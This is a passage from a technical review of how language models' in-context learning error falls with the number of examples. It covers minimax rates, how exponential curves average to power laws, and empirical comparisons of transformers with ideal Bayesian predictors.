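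After m examples, the slopes that are still plausible lie within roughly 1/√m of the true one, so the squared error of the prediction is about 1/m. With d independent weights instead of one slope, each adds about 1/m, for a total of about d/m. This is called the parametric rate because a fixed number of parameters describes the task. The five-weight tasks that Nguyen and colleagues analysed follow it, with an error of 5/(m − 6). Lin and Lee's two stages combine both forms, with error falling exponentially as the model chooses a cluster and as a power law as it adjusts the slope within that cluster.

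Ambiguity, which is one minus the highest posterior probability, is the wrong measure for tasks with a continuous parameter such as a slope. Every individual slope has a posterior probability of zero, so ambiguity is always one, and the zero-shot bound allows any error, however good the predictions are. If we group the slopes into bins, we can instead measure the doubt about which bin is right. That doubt typically falls exponentially with the number of examples, but the predictor may still be wrong by up to the width of a bin, and narrower bins take more examples to tell apart.

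The exponent also depends on how error is measured. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) gives the example of estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. The typical distance between the estimate and the truth falls as m^(−1/2), while the excess log loss falls as 1/m.

A right-or-wrong score can turn even this learner's curve into an exponential one. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time and the learner must say which side is more likely. It answers wrongly only if tails have come up at least as often as heads, which has probability at most e^(−0.08m) after m flips. Its estimate of the coin's bias still improves slowly, but the remaining error no longer affects the answer. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* describes two strong assumptions under which machine-learning systems have exponential curves, a clear margin between classes and a deliberate choice of training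 examples. The second is also why a prompt can identify a task so quickly when its demonstrations are chosen to distinguish that task from others.

### Tasks with no fixed formula

A model may have to predict house prices from a few sales without a formula that links a house's features to its price. Statisticians call this a nonparametric problem. The only assumption is that the unknown function is smooth, so similar inputs have similar outputs.

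The achievable rate follows from a trade-off. To predict at a new point, the learner averages the outputs of examples within a distance h of it.

1. A larger h brings in examples where the function has a different value. For a function of smoothness s, this adds a squared error of about h^(2s).
2. A smaller h leaves fewer examples to average. With d input features, about m·h^d examples lie within the distance, so noise adds an error of about 1/(m·h^d).
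3. The total is lowest when the two errors are about equal, which happens at h = m^(−1/(2s+d)).

The resulting squared error is of order

m^(−2s/(2s+d))

This is the minimax rate, meaning the best rate any method can guarantee for the hardest function in the class. The smoothness s is roughly how many times the function can be differentiated. The next table sets s to 2.

| What the learner must find | Exponent | Factor by which examples must grow to halve the error |
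|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of weights | 1 | 2 |
| A smooth function of 1 input | 0.80 | 2.4 |
| A smooth function of 2 inputs | 0.67 | 2.8 |
| A smooth function of 10 inputs | 0.29 | 11 |
| A smooth function of 100 inputs | 0.04 | 67 million |

A prompt could never hold enough examples for the last row, so if models do learn such tasks from a few examples, they must bring other knowledge to them. Kim, Nakamaki and Suzuki, in *Transformers are Minimax Optimal Nonparametric In-Context Learners*, show how pre-training could supply it. Their model is a deep network that turns each input into N numerical features, followed by one attention layer that combines the examples. They pre-train it on T different tasks. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the squared error on a new task is at most about

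N^(−2s/d) + N/m + N²/T

The first term is the error from describing the function with only N features. The second is the error from estimating the features' weights from m examples. The third is the error from learning the features from a limited number of pre-training tasks. With the best choice of N and enough tasks, the sum matches the minimax rate up to a logarithmic factor. The number of tasks must grow faster than the prompt length m. For example, it must grow as m^1.2 for a function of one input with s = 2.

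The minimax rate applies when smoothness is the only information a learner has about the function. Pre-training can provide more. If all the tasks are built from the same features, a model that has learned those features needs the prompt only to find their weights. Kim and colleagues prove that a transformer can then beat the rate that smoothness alone would allow. In the extreme case, where a fixed set of N features describes every task exactly, the first term disappears and the error from the prompt falls as N/m, so pre-training has turned a nonparametric problem into a parametric one. These results assume that training finds the best possible parameters for the transformer, and no method reaches the faster rate with too few pre-training tasks.

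Data can also vary in fewer ways than the number of features suggests. A photograph contains millions of numbers, but photographs of one object from different angles vary in only a few ways. *Nonparametric In-Context Learning under Growing Geometric Complexity* (Seo and Kim, 2026) studies inputs that lie on several separate surfaces of low dimension. The exponent then depends on the dimension of the surface, not on the number of recorded features. If 100 features vary along only two directions, the row of the table for two inputs applies. However, if the inputs fall into ten equally common groups, 100 examples are only about as useful as ten would be without the split, because examples from one group help little with predictions in another.

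Seo and Kim also prove that no amount of pre-training beats their rate for worst-case tasks. This doesn't contradict the faster rates above, since worst-case tasks may share no useful features. The transformer they construct receives the dimension and smoothness of the relevant surface in advance, which a real model would have to work out.

### The next answer and the average so far

Some theorems concern the error on the next answer after m examples. Others concern the average error over all answers up to that point, including those the model gave after seeing almost no examples. This average can follow a power law even when the error on the next answer falls exponentially.

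Suppose the error is 1 before any example and halves with each one.

| Examples so far | Error on the next answer | Average error over the answers so far |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 0.0039 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0.000015 | 0.125 |
| 32 | 0.0000000002 | 0.0625 |

The errors add up to almost exactly 2, nearly all from the first few answers. The average error over m answers is therefore about 2/m, which keeps halving with each doubling of m long after the learner has stopped making mistakes. Hutter likewise notes that his own exponential curves become 1/n when averaged over time.

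Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of In-Context Learning*, use the averaged kind of error. They split the average logarithmic penalty over a sequence of length m into two parts. The first is the penalty that even a predictor who knew the task would incur. The second is the information that the sequence carries about the task, divided by m. When the tasks have a finite entropy H, this second part is at most H/m. For N equally likely tasks, H is log(N), which gives the earlier bound of log(N)/m.

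The result is a 1/m bound, but when H is finite and the examples are independent given the task, the ideal predictor's expected penalty on the next example must eventually fall faster than 1/m. This penalty never rises as examples are added, and if it fell only as 1/m, the total would grow like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which has no limit, and would eventually exceed H. For a continuous family with d parameters, H is infinite. The excess penalty on the next example is then about d/(2m), and the total grows slowly without limit.

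The error depends heavily on how much the predictor has to learn from the sequence. Jeon and colleagues also bound the error of learning an entire transformer from a single sequence that it generated. For a tiny transformer with two layers, a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, an attention dimension of 64 and a 1,000-token context, the bound on the average excess penalty falls to 1 only after about 105 million tokens. If the predictor already knew a million equally likely transformers of this kind and only had to identify the right one, its total excess penalty would be at most log(1,000,000), or about 13.8. Jeon and colleagues use such a mixture of transformers to explain how a model could learn from a short prompt.

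Hahn and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, bound the total number of wrong answers. They assume that text comes from a grammar whose operations, such as "name the capital of x", can be repeated and recombined. Someone gives an ideal predictor a first input, then the first pair and a second input, and so on up to n inputs. On average over random sequences of inputs, the number of mistakes is at most of order

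R_n + D

D is the length of the task's description in the grammar, and R_n is how much longer the description becomes when the text repeats the operation n times. If the grammar can describe lists briefly, R_n barely grows with n, and the total number of mistakes hardly depends on the length of the prompt.

A simpler case shows why the number of mistakes is limited. Suppose there are 1,001 equally likely tasks, each with exactly one correct answer to every input. If the ideal predictor's first choice is wrong, the right answer had a probability of at most one half, so seeing it rules out tasks that held at least half of the remaining probability. After ten such mistakes, the surviving tasks would hold at most 1/1,024 of the original probability. But the true task alone started with 1/1,001 and is never ruled out, so the predictor can make at most nine mistakes. Its error rate over 90 answers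 is therefore at most 10%. The argument doesn't limit when the mistakes happen, so one could still come at the very end.

### How exponential curves average to a power law

Published learning curves usually average over many tasks. The average can follow a power law even when the error on every task falls exponentially, because the error on easy tasks soon nears zero and the average then depends mostly on hard tasks, where error falls more slowly.

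Suppose the error on a task with learning rate λ is e^(−λm). Some tasks have close rivals and so a low λ. Let λ vary across tasks according to a Gamma distribution with shape 1 and rate 4, which has the density 4e^(−4λ) and an average of 0.25. The average error is the integral of each task's error weighted by this density:

∫ 4e^(−4λ) · e^(−λm) dλ = 4 ∫ e^(−(4+m)λ) dλ = 4/(4 + m)

where the integrals run from zero to infinity. The table compares this average with the error on the middle task, which learns faster than half the tasks and slower than the other half.

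| Demonstrations | Average error over tasks | Error on the middle task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 28 | 0.125 | 0.008 |
| 60 | 0.063 | 0.00003 |

After 60 examples, the median task's error is negligible. About 5% of the tasks still have an error above one half, and they account for just over half of the average error. As a forecast for a single task, the average curve is therefore nearly always wrong, and it usually overestimates the error.

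If the rates follow a Gamma distribution with shape a, the average is [4/(4 + m)]^a, so the shape is the exponent of the power law. With a smaller shape, more tasks have rates near zero, so the average falls more slowly. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* includes this result as a general proposition about mixtures of exponential curves.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found the same mathematics when a model attempts a problem k times and needs only one correct attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which is exponential in k. Yet average results over a set of problems had followed a power law. Averaging can produce this when p varies between problems. For example, if p is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the average failure rate is 1/(k + 1).

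They checked this with Pythia, a family of open language models, on 128 problems from the MATH mathematics test. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with the number of attempts k, while the average failure rate fell as a power law. They also prove that the power law's exponent depends only on problems with success rates near zero. If the density of success rates p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero, the average failure rate falls as k^(−b), and under mild conditions the converse holds too. The model doesn't learn from repeated attempts, so these results are not evidence about demonstrations. In both settings, though, a power law in an average may reflect the choice of test problems more than the learner.

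The paper estimates how success rates are distributed across problems and calculates the curve from that, instead of fitting a line to the average. On artificial data with a known exponent, this gave a relative error about ten times smaller. Someone forecasting the effect of longer prompts could similarly measure the learning rate on each task first.

A power law of this kind need not continue forever. Any finite benchmark has a slowest task, which eventually dominates the average error, and from then on the curve is exponential. If the slowest task had a rate of 0.05, the average error could not exceed e^(−0.05m), or 0.7% after 100 examples, while 4/(4 + m) would give 3.8%.

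Mixing can also happen inside a single task. Hutter analyses a learner that only memorises, so it answers correctly if it has seen the item before and otherwise makes an error. When M items are equally common, the expected error after m examples is about e^(−m/M). When a few items are common and most are rare, as with words in a text, the error follows a power law because the rare items take longest to appear. For example, if the i-th most common item has a frequency proportional to 1/i², the error is about 0.89/√m. Hutter's subject is training data, but the argument would also apply to a prompt about irregular plurals, where "mouse → mice" doesn't help with "ox".

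### Fitting curves to measurements

Arora and colleagues tested the competing forms directly. Their Bayesian curve comes from the mixture of tasks. With two tasks of prior probability ρ₁ and ρ₂, which give each example a probability of P₁ and P₂, the predicted probability of the next example after m examples is

(ρ₁P₁^(m+1) + ρ₂P₂^(m+1)) / (ρ₁P₁^m + ρ₂P₂^m)

With the priors and probabilities from the example of opposites and related words, this formula gives the same answers as the earlier table. The curve levels off at P₁, and the remaining gap eventually shrinks exponentially, by a factor of P₂/P₁ with each example. The formula assumes that the examples are identical. To allow for examples that carry more or less information, Arora and colleagues multiply m by an efficiency factor estimated from the data.

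They trained small transformers on GINC, the artificial language with five hidden tasks, and recorded the probability of the correct answer as they added examples. They then fitted four curves to these probabilities, first using all the points, then using only the first 5% of each measured curve to predict the rest. Each score is the typical error divided by the average measured probability, so lower is better.

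| Curve | Formula | Fit to all points | Forecast from the first 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | C·m^(−α) + K | 0.0274 | 0.0621 |
| Bounded power law | C·(1 + m/m₀)^(−α) + K | 0.0272 | 0.1138 |
| Logistic | C/(1 + (m/m₀)^(−α)) + K | 0.0268 | 0.0814 |
| Bayesian | the mixture above | 0.0279 | 0.0493 |

All four curves fitted the complete data almost equally well, so a good fit is weak evidence for any of them. They differed much more in forecasting, where the Bayesian curve's error was about a fifth lower than the ordinary power law's and less than half the bounded power law's. The bounded power law has an extra parameter, which the first few points may not determine. It is also exactly the curve that a Gamma mixture of exponentials produces, with C = 1, m₀ = 4 and K = 0 in the example above.

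The Bayesian curve had an advantage here because GINC is a mixture of a few separate tasks, and nobody knows whether ordinary text has this structure. The curve's fitted values were sensible, with roughly equal priors for the five equally common tasks and an efficiency factor that tended to rise with the length of the examples.

Arora and colleagues repeated the fits on seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion weights, using a mix of tests that included two multiple-choice reasoning benchmarks. Average errors ranged from 0.160 for the logistic curve to 0.168 for the power law, and most differences were not statistically significant. This comparison measured only how well the curves fitted, and fit had not separated them on GINC either. Arora and colleagues conclude that real models' behaviour is compatible with Bayesian inference but does not prove it.

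### The floor under the curve

Three of the four formulas contain a constant K, the level at which the curve flattens. On a plot of error, K is the error that remains however many examples are given. The value chosen for K can determine whether a curve looks exponential. The small Qwen model that Skianis and Likas tested is an example. Its average error fell from 57.6% with one demonstration to 10.4% with thirty-two.

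| Demonstrations | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error above a floor of 5% | 52.6 | 17.3 | 9.9 | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| Error above a floor of 10% | 47.6 | 12.3 | 4.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

If the error floor is 5%, each doubling from one to sixteen demonstrations removes about 43% of the error above the floor, which is almost exactly a power law with an exponent of 0.8. But this power law predicts a total error of 8.3% with thirty-two demonstrations, well below the measured 10.4%. If the floor is 10%, each demonstration between four and sixteen removes about 21% of the error above it, which is almost exactly exponential. But extending this curve back to one demonstration predicts an error of about 35%, well below the measured 57.6%. Five points, each averaged over six tasks, can't settle which form is right.

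Nguyen and colleagues ran into the same problem when they converted the value of a description into a number of examples. For one of their estimates, they fitted a Bayesian learning curve plus a floor to the errors of six language models. Some of the measured curves were nearly flat at high counts, and Phi-4's error rose from 20.3 to 20.4 between 32 and 64 examples. On a flat curve, a small change in error corresponds to a large change in the number of examples. With eight examples in the prompt, a precise description was worth 17 additional examples to gpt-oss-20b by their main method, but 9.2 by the fitted curve. The medians were steadier, with no model's median changing by more than 1.4 examples across the methods they compared.

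### Power laws in video models

*Video models are in-context learners* (Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2026) fits power laws to models that generate video. The main test used Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 and a rule that scrambles the colours of an image by swapping, inverting and shifting its red, green and blue values. Every prompt stated the rule in words and included zero to ten examples. Without examples, the output was about as far from the correct image as the unaltered input.

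From one example onwards, the fitted error fell by 5.9% each time the number of examples doubled, which gives an exponent of log₂(0.941), or about −0.088. Going from one example to ten removes about 18% of the error, and halving the error would take about 2,700 times as many examples, if the curve continued that far. The fit explained 86% of the variation between the ten points. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested it against a flat line but not against an exponential curve with a floor. They therefore showed that more examples help, but not that the decline is a power law.

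The prompt stated the rule, so doubt about the rule also cannot be the main cause of the slow part of the curve. One example may have shown the model what the output should look like, and the later ones may have helped it carry out the rule. Results were similar when Omni had to colour a film scene by the direction each surface faces. Much of its error came from using the wrong convention for which colours stood for which directions. After the researchers corrected for that mismatch, the average error was 55.3 degrees without examples, 47.0 with one and 46.1 with five. One example gave nearly all the benefit, as expected if it mostly identified the format.

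Some curves fitted neither form because the error fell and then rose again. In a task that involved predicting where a rolling ball would land, the error was lowest with two or three examples. The models sometimes blended the layouts of several examples into one scene. For this task, the examples also shared the screen with the query, so each extra one could leave fewer pixels for the answer.

On the colour task, the researchers ran ten attempts for each image and ranked them. Adding examples improved the best attempts substantially, but the worst attempt stayed about as bad. The slow decline in average error therefore combines large gains in some attempts with almost none in others.

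## Do real language models use examples as efficiently as the theories say?

The theories describe an ideal predictor that makes the best possible use of a prompt, given its prior. Small transformers trained on artificial tasks come close to this ideal with a few examples but fall further behind as examples are added. Commercial language models differ from it more clearly, at least when they answer immediately. Models that reason at length before answering can learn far more from the same examples, and the theories don't describe how.

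### Two parts of the error

Measuring how far a model falls short of the ideal requires knowing the ideal predictions, so most of this research uses artificial tasks. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) trained transformers from scratch on prompts made of input–output pairs from random linear functions. On new functions, their predictions were about as accurate as those of least squares, the optimal method for that problem.

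Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, split the average squared error of any model into two parts:

error = Bayes gap + posterior variance

The Bayes gap is the average squared difference between the model's prediction and the ideal predictor's. The posterior variance is the ideal predictor's own error, which arises because the examples leave some doubt about the task. Suppose the examples leave two equally probable answers, 4 and 6. The ideal prediction is 5, with an average squared error of 1. A model that predicts 5.5 has an average squared error of (2.25 + 0.25)/2, or 1.25, of which 0.25 is the gap. The ambiguity bound of Jiao and colleagues also had one term for pre-training and one for doubt about the task, but it gave only an upper limit, while the Bayes gap and the posterior variance add up exactly to the model's error.

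Only more informative examples can reduce the posterior variance. Wakayama and Suzuki assume that each task belongs to one of T families, such as linear or curved functions. After m examples, the posterior variance is at most the best error that any method could guarantee within the true family, plus

5B² · [(1 − a)/a · e^(−Dm/2) + (T − 1) · e^(−Cm)]

Here a is the prior probability of the true family, B is the largest value a function can take, and D is the average evidence per example against the closest rival family. C is a rate smaller than D that allows for unlucky examples. As in Lin and Lee's calculation, uncertainty about the family shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. This leaves the slower learning within the family, and the prior again enters only once.

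This bound is loose for short prompts. Suppose two families are equally common, B = 1, D = 0.5, and the evidence from single examples varies around D with a standard deviation of 1. Then C is about 0.03, and the extra term takes about 52 examples to fall below 1. Since the variance can never exceed 1, the bound is uninformative until then. A simple odds calculation gives 99 to 1 in favor of the correct family after about nine examples.

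The Bayes gap depends on pre-training. For a simplified transformer that averages its examples with equal weight, Wakayama and Suzuki bound it, up to constants and logarithms, by

F^(−2s/d) + F/(pN) + 1/N

where F is the number of features the network computes, N is the number of pre-training prompts, p is the number of examples in each, s is the smoothness of the ideal predictor, and d is the number of values in one example. Longer pre-training prompts reduce the middle term but not the last, because each prompt shows only one task.

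They also trained an ordinary GPT-2-style transformer on a mixture of linear and non-linear functions. The gap generally shrank with more or longer pre-training prompts. After enough pre-training, the model's error closely followed the ideal predictor's, and within a few examples it approached the error of a predictor that knew the family in advance. Since developers pre-train language models on enormous amounts of text, Wakayama and Suzuki suggest that essentially only the posterior variance remains in practice, but other measurements make this doubtful.

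### The cost of a small gap

In *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, Joo and Klabjan (2025) compared a transformer with the best method using a *performance ratio*, which is the number of examples the transformer needs to reach a given error divided by the number the best method needs. A ratio of 1.5 means the transformer needs 50% more examples.

Each of their tasks was a noisy curve made of up to ten sine and cosine frequencies, and the learner had to infer both the number of frequencies and their weights. They trained a separate transformer for each of nine combinations of noise and signal strength, using prompts of 50 examples, and tested it on prompts of up to 100. The ideal predictor fits a curve for every possible number of frequencies and averages the results, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

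The ratio was at most 1.1 for easy targets, which took up to 19 examples on average. It rose to about 1.2 for harder targets and about 1.45 for the hardest. The transformer's error kept falling as it saw more examples, so an ordinary learning curve would not have shown this loss of efficiency.

A constant gap in error is enough to produce this pattern, for example if the ideal predictor's error after m examples is 1/m and the transformer's is 1/m + 0.01.

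| Target error | Examples, ideal predictor | Examples, transformer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 25 | 1.25 |
| 0.03 | 33 | 50 | 1.5 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 100 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 100 | never | – |

The ratio is q/(q − g) for a target q and a gap g. It is near one when the target is much larger than the gap, and it grows without limit as the target falls toward the gap.

Joo and Klabjan also compared the transformer with standard statistical methods that pick a single number of frequencies instead of averaging. For easy targets, the transformer needed the fewest examples in every scenario. For the hardest targets, it failed in about 20% of cases even with three times as many examples as the best method. The statistical methods, by contrast, did badly with few examples and improved with more.

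They conclude that the loss is inherent in in-context learning. Their proof assumes that the gap never falls below some fixed amount, however many examples the prompt contains, and most of the conclusion follows from that assumption. Their tests support it, since larger models and longer pre-training prompts lowered the gap but did not make it vanish as examples were added. By Wakayama and Suzuki's bound, more pre-training should shrink the gap further, so the loss would appear only at harder targets. Any trained model still has some gap, and with enough examples the gap becomes most of its error.

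Gagnon, Elmoznino and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Token Prediction Should be Ambiguity-Sensitive*, seem to find the reverse, that transformers are furthest from the ideal when they have seen little of a sequence. Their sequences came from families of about 12,000 related hidden Markov models built from shared parts, for which they could calculate the ideal prediction exactly. The transformers' divergence from the ideal was almost zero at the start, rose over the next tokens, and then fell steadily until it levelled off. The early rise appeared in all four model sizes, and training with more emphasis on short sequences did not remove it.

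The two results are compatible because the same gap from the ideal error takes more extra examples to close later in the prompt. If the ideal error after m examples is 1/m, a model with a gap of 0.03 needs about one extra example to match the ideal error after five. With a gap of only 0.01, it needs fifty extra examples to match the ideal error after fifty. A model can therefore be further from the ideal predictor at the start and still use its first examples efficiently.

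Gagnon and colleagues attribute the bump to limited computation per token. A transformer does roughly the same amount of work for every token, but weighing thousands of possible processes takes more work than continuing one known process.

### Many plausible continuations

Next-token distributions are also harder for language models to learn accurately when many tokens are plausible, as Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) show in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*. They use "ambiguity" to mean the spread of probability over next tokens, which differs from doubt about the task. A request to name any animal is a clear task with many possible answers. A prompt can also leave it unclear whether to use British or American English and still have one correct next word.

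They analyse a network's final layer, which turns a vector of h numbers into probabilities for a vocabulary of d tokens, in contexts where k next tokens are equally likely.

- The number of contexts the layer can store is roughly proportional to hd/k, so contexts with ten possible next tokens take up ten times as much capacity as those with one.
- To represent every such distribution exactly, h must be at least 2k.
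- Training takes longer when k is larger, because each possible token appears less often.
- Each training example shows only one of the k tokens, which adds noise.

One test used a transformer with 4 million weights and artificial text in which the next word depended only on the previous two. Among contexts that were equally common in training, the model's error was larger when more words could follow. The model typically gave some probability to words that could never follow. Larger vectors helped mainly in contexts with many possible next words, while more training helped in all contexts about equally.

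Nobody knows the true probabilities for real text, so Zucchet and colleagues compared the predictions of OLMo-2 1B, an open model with about a billion weights, with those of the 13-billion-weight version. The predictions differed more in contexts with more plausible continuations. This evidence is indirect because the larger model is also imperfect.

The finding affects how to read the ambiguity bound, which adds the pre-training error to the uncertainty about the task as if the two were unrelated. When plausible tasks have different answers, as with "Albert Einstein was", the ideal predictor spreads its probability over many words, and a trained model reproduces this spread less accurately. Demonstrations that settle the task would often reduce both terms. If many answers remain possible after the examples, only the uncertainty about the task falls.

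### Does the average prediction drift?

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests language models without needing to know their priors, using the *martingale property*. If a Bayesian predictor samples the next few observations from its own probabilities and then predicts again, its new prediction must on average equal the old one, because the sampled data add no information.

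Suppose a predictor starts with a uniform prior over a coin's bias and is given three heads and one tail. It assigns heads a probability of 2/3. If it then generates another flip itself and adds it to the data, the probability rises to 5/7 after a head and falls to 4/7 after a tail. The average is 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7, which is still 2/3. A predictor that overreacted, going to 0.80 after a head and 0.60 after a tail, would average 0.73, so its own generated flips would make it more confident in heads on average.

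The property matters, for example, when a drug company halfway through a trial uses a model to predict results for patients it has not yet observed. If the predictions drift, the estimated effect of the drug depends on how many patients the model simulates. The property also guarantees that more text does not increase ambiguity on average, so this guarantee may not hold for a model whose predictions drift.

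Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models up to GPT-4. In one test, the models were given 50 results of a biased coin and continued the sequence. Most models passed when they generated 25 more results, with GPT-4 the main exception, but more of them failed when they generated 100. In a test with numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and GPT-3.5 failed under other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a test with short texts about patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

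The original GPT-3 did better on the coin test than GPT-3.5, which did better than GPT-4. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may explain this. That is plausible, since the theories describe a model trained only to continue text.

Another test measured how quickly the models' uncertainty about the coin's bias decreased. The spread of a Bayesian's beliefs shrinks at a known rate as results accumulate. The spread shrank at close to that rate for GPT-3 and Mistral, but more slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had seen few results.

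These results rule out exact Bayesian inference, but they don't show how much accuracy the models lose. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, the chance of at least one error is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100, so small imperfections could produce many of the failures on long sequences. Answering a single query after a prompt doesn't require the model to generate its own observations, so errors wouldn't accumulate this way. Passing the test wouldn't show that a model uses examples efficiently, because a model that always gave heads a probability of one half, regardless of what it had seen, would also pass.

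### Programs with an exact answer

*Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (Ozelim and Zenil, 2026) compares current models directly with an ideal predictor. Ozelim and Zenil built a tiny programming language with five instructions that act on a row of bits, and listed all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions. Shorter programs have a higher prior probability. A prompt shows what one hidden program does to several inputs, and the model must predict its output for another. Because the list is complete, they can calculate the exact posterior after every example.

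They tested 105 set-ups, from models with 0.8 billion weights to the largest commercial ones. The best answered 92% of the questions correctly. But of the 46 set-ups whose probabilities were available, 45 were further from the ideal probabilities than a predictor that chose 0, 1 or "end" at random at each step. Larger models were more accurate, but their probabilities were no closer to the ideal ones.

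Adding examples also sometimes made the models fail tasks they had already solved. They lost one solved task for every two they gained. Some loss is normal, since an example can briefly favour the wrong program, but the ideal predictor lost only one for every nine it gained and always recovered it.

The models did not know how the hidden programs had been chosen, so even a model that reasoned perfectly could start from a different prior and differ from this reference. Ozelim and Zenil say that the distance from the reference therefore does not show that the models are irrational, and they add a test that allows for other priors. By the earlier bound, a Bayesian that gives the true program a prior probability of w has a total penalty of at most log₂(1/w) bits. In 86.7% of nearly 24,000 sequences, the models' penalty had already exceeded 10 bits, so a Bayesian with the same penalties must have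 given the true program a prior below 1 in 1,024. The models could still be Bayesian, because a model trained on ordinary text might reasonably consider these programs that improbable.

### The order of the examples

Under Bayes' rule, the order of independent examples makes no difference, but it strongly affected early models. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu and colleagues (2021) found that reordering the same few examples could move a model from near the best known accuracy to guessing. The small transformers that Xie and colleagues trained on artificial text were similarly sensitive to order.

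Sensitivity to example order depends on the test. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) gave GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral and Phi-3.5 up to 100 examples of puzzles about strings, graphs and mazes. Shuffling the examples gave only marginally better average accuracy than keeping them in a fixed order. However, large gains on some prompts could have cancelled large losses on others in that average. Long prompts may also be more stable, because any single position matters less. GPT-4o did worse when every query came with a newly drawn set of examples, which suggests that the choice of examples mattered more than their order.

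Reviews still warn that the order of examples matters. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) lists order, format and selection as factors that can dramatically change the output. *In-Context Learning for Diagram Code Generation* (2026) cites Cobbina and Zhou (2025) for a bias that depends on where the examples appear in the prompt, and notes that adding examples therefore doesn't guarantee an improvement. This sensitivity is part of the Bayes gap, so more informative examples won't necessarily remove it.

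### Comparison with simple classifiers

de Wynter also compared the language models with three older methods: decision trees, nearest neighbours, which copies the labels of the most similar examples, and a small neural network. The table gives accuracy on the five puzzles where he ran these methods. He deliberately flipped 5% of the labels, so a learner that had found the rule would score about 95%.

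| Puzzle (accuracy in %) | Best language model | Average of language models, best prompt | Best older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the number of zeros even? | 90 | 80 | 95 |
| Does the string contain a given pattern? | 96 | 94 | 87 |
| Is one half the reverse of the other? | 77 | 61 | 72 |
| Do these stack operations give this result? | 92 | 73 | 72 |
| Is the vending machine's balance right? | 94 | 81 | 84 |

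The best language model beat the older methods on every puzzle except counting zeros, but the average model beat them on only two, one of them by a single point. The comparison doesn't measure sample efficiency, though. The older methods could learn from 2,000 training examples, and the language models had at most 100. But most of the best prompts also described the puzzle in words, which the older methods could not use.

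Average accuracy peaked at 50 or 100 examples in seven of the nine puzzles, so a handful was rarely enough. The rules were exact, and a few well-chosen examples would have ruled out most alternatives, which suggests that the models used the examples inefficiently. In one puzzle, where the task was to calculate a vending machine's final balance, no model scored above 20%, and more examples hardly helped.

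Accuracy also fell when the test inputs came from a different distribution than the examples, although the rule stayed the same. A learner that had identified the rule would not be affected. Wakayama and Suzuki predict this drop theoretically, because a change in the input distribution affects how closely a trained model matches the ideal predictor. In de Wynter's tests, prompts that asked the model to reason in steps lost the most accuracy, even though they gave the highest accuracy on four puzzles.

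### Comparison with fine-tuning

A gap that hurts performance more with longer prompts would also cause fine-tuning to overtake prompting as the number of examples grows, which is what Bornschein and colleagues found.

Lampinen and colleagues show that the result also depends on what the learner has to do with the data. Besides their descriptions of celebrities, they invented a procedure that resembles taking a derivative, and tested combinations of rules absent from the training examples. Prompting beat fine-tuning, especially with few examples. Their tests of facts gave a similar result with much longer prompts containing all or much of a training set. For the largest sets, they included only an eighth of the documents, because interference made the model's answers worse as the prompt grew.

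The researchers then combined prompting with fine-tuning. They gave the model the training data in its prompt, had it write rephrasings, reversals and further inferences, and added these to the fine-tuning data. The new fine-tuned model did about as well as prompting, or better, in many of the tests. The added text came only from the original data and the model, so ordinary fine-tuning had left much of the information in its examples unused. Neither prompting nor ordinary fine-tuning is a good measure of what the examples contain.

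### Do examples still help current models?

Instruction-tuned models often need few or no examples when the instruction is clear. In de Wynter's tests, each added example raised GPT-4o's accuracy about eight times as much, on average, when the prompt contained only examples as when it also described the puzzle. Part of the gain with examples alone came from learning the answer format, because he counted answers in the wrong format as errors.

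DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its reasoning model R1 reported that few-shot prompts consistently lowered the model's performance, and it recommended describing the problem without examples. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that models such as Qwen2.5 did no better at mathematical reasoning with worked examples than with a zero-shot instruction to reason step by step. The examples mainly affected the format of the answers.

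The theories can explain why examples bring no gain on mathematics questions. Such a question usually states the task completely, so there is almost no ambiguity for examples to reduce. The theories cannot so easily explain why examples would make performance worse, since an ideal predictor could ignore examples that added no information. A drop in performance suggests that the examples widened the gap between the model and an ideal predictor, for instance by leading the model to imitate their short solutions instead of reasoning in its own way.

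Examples still help current models when the instruction leaves part of the task unspecified, as in Tong and colleagues' experiments on Qwen3 and Nguyen and colleagues' message-sorting test.

### Hidden rules and long reasoning

Each puzzle in the ARC-AGI-2 test shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some transformation. The solver must work out the transformation from these examples alone and apply it to a new grid. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to results from ARC Prize, the test's organiser, that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

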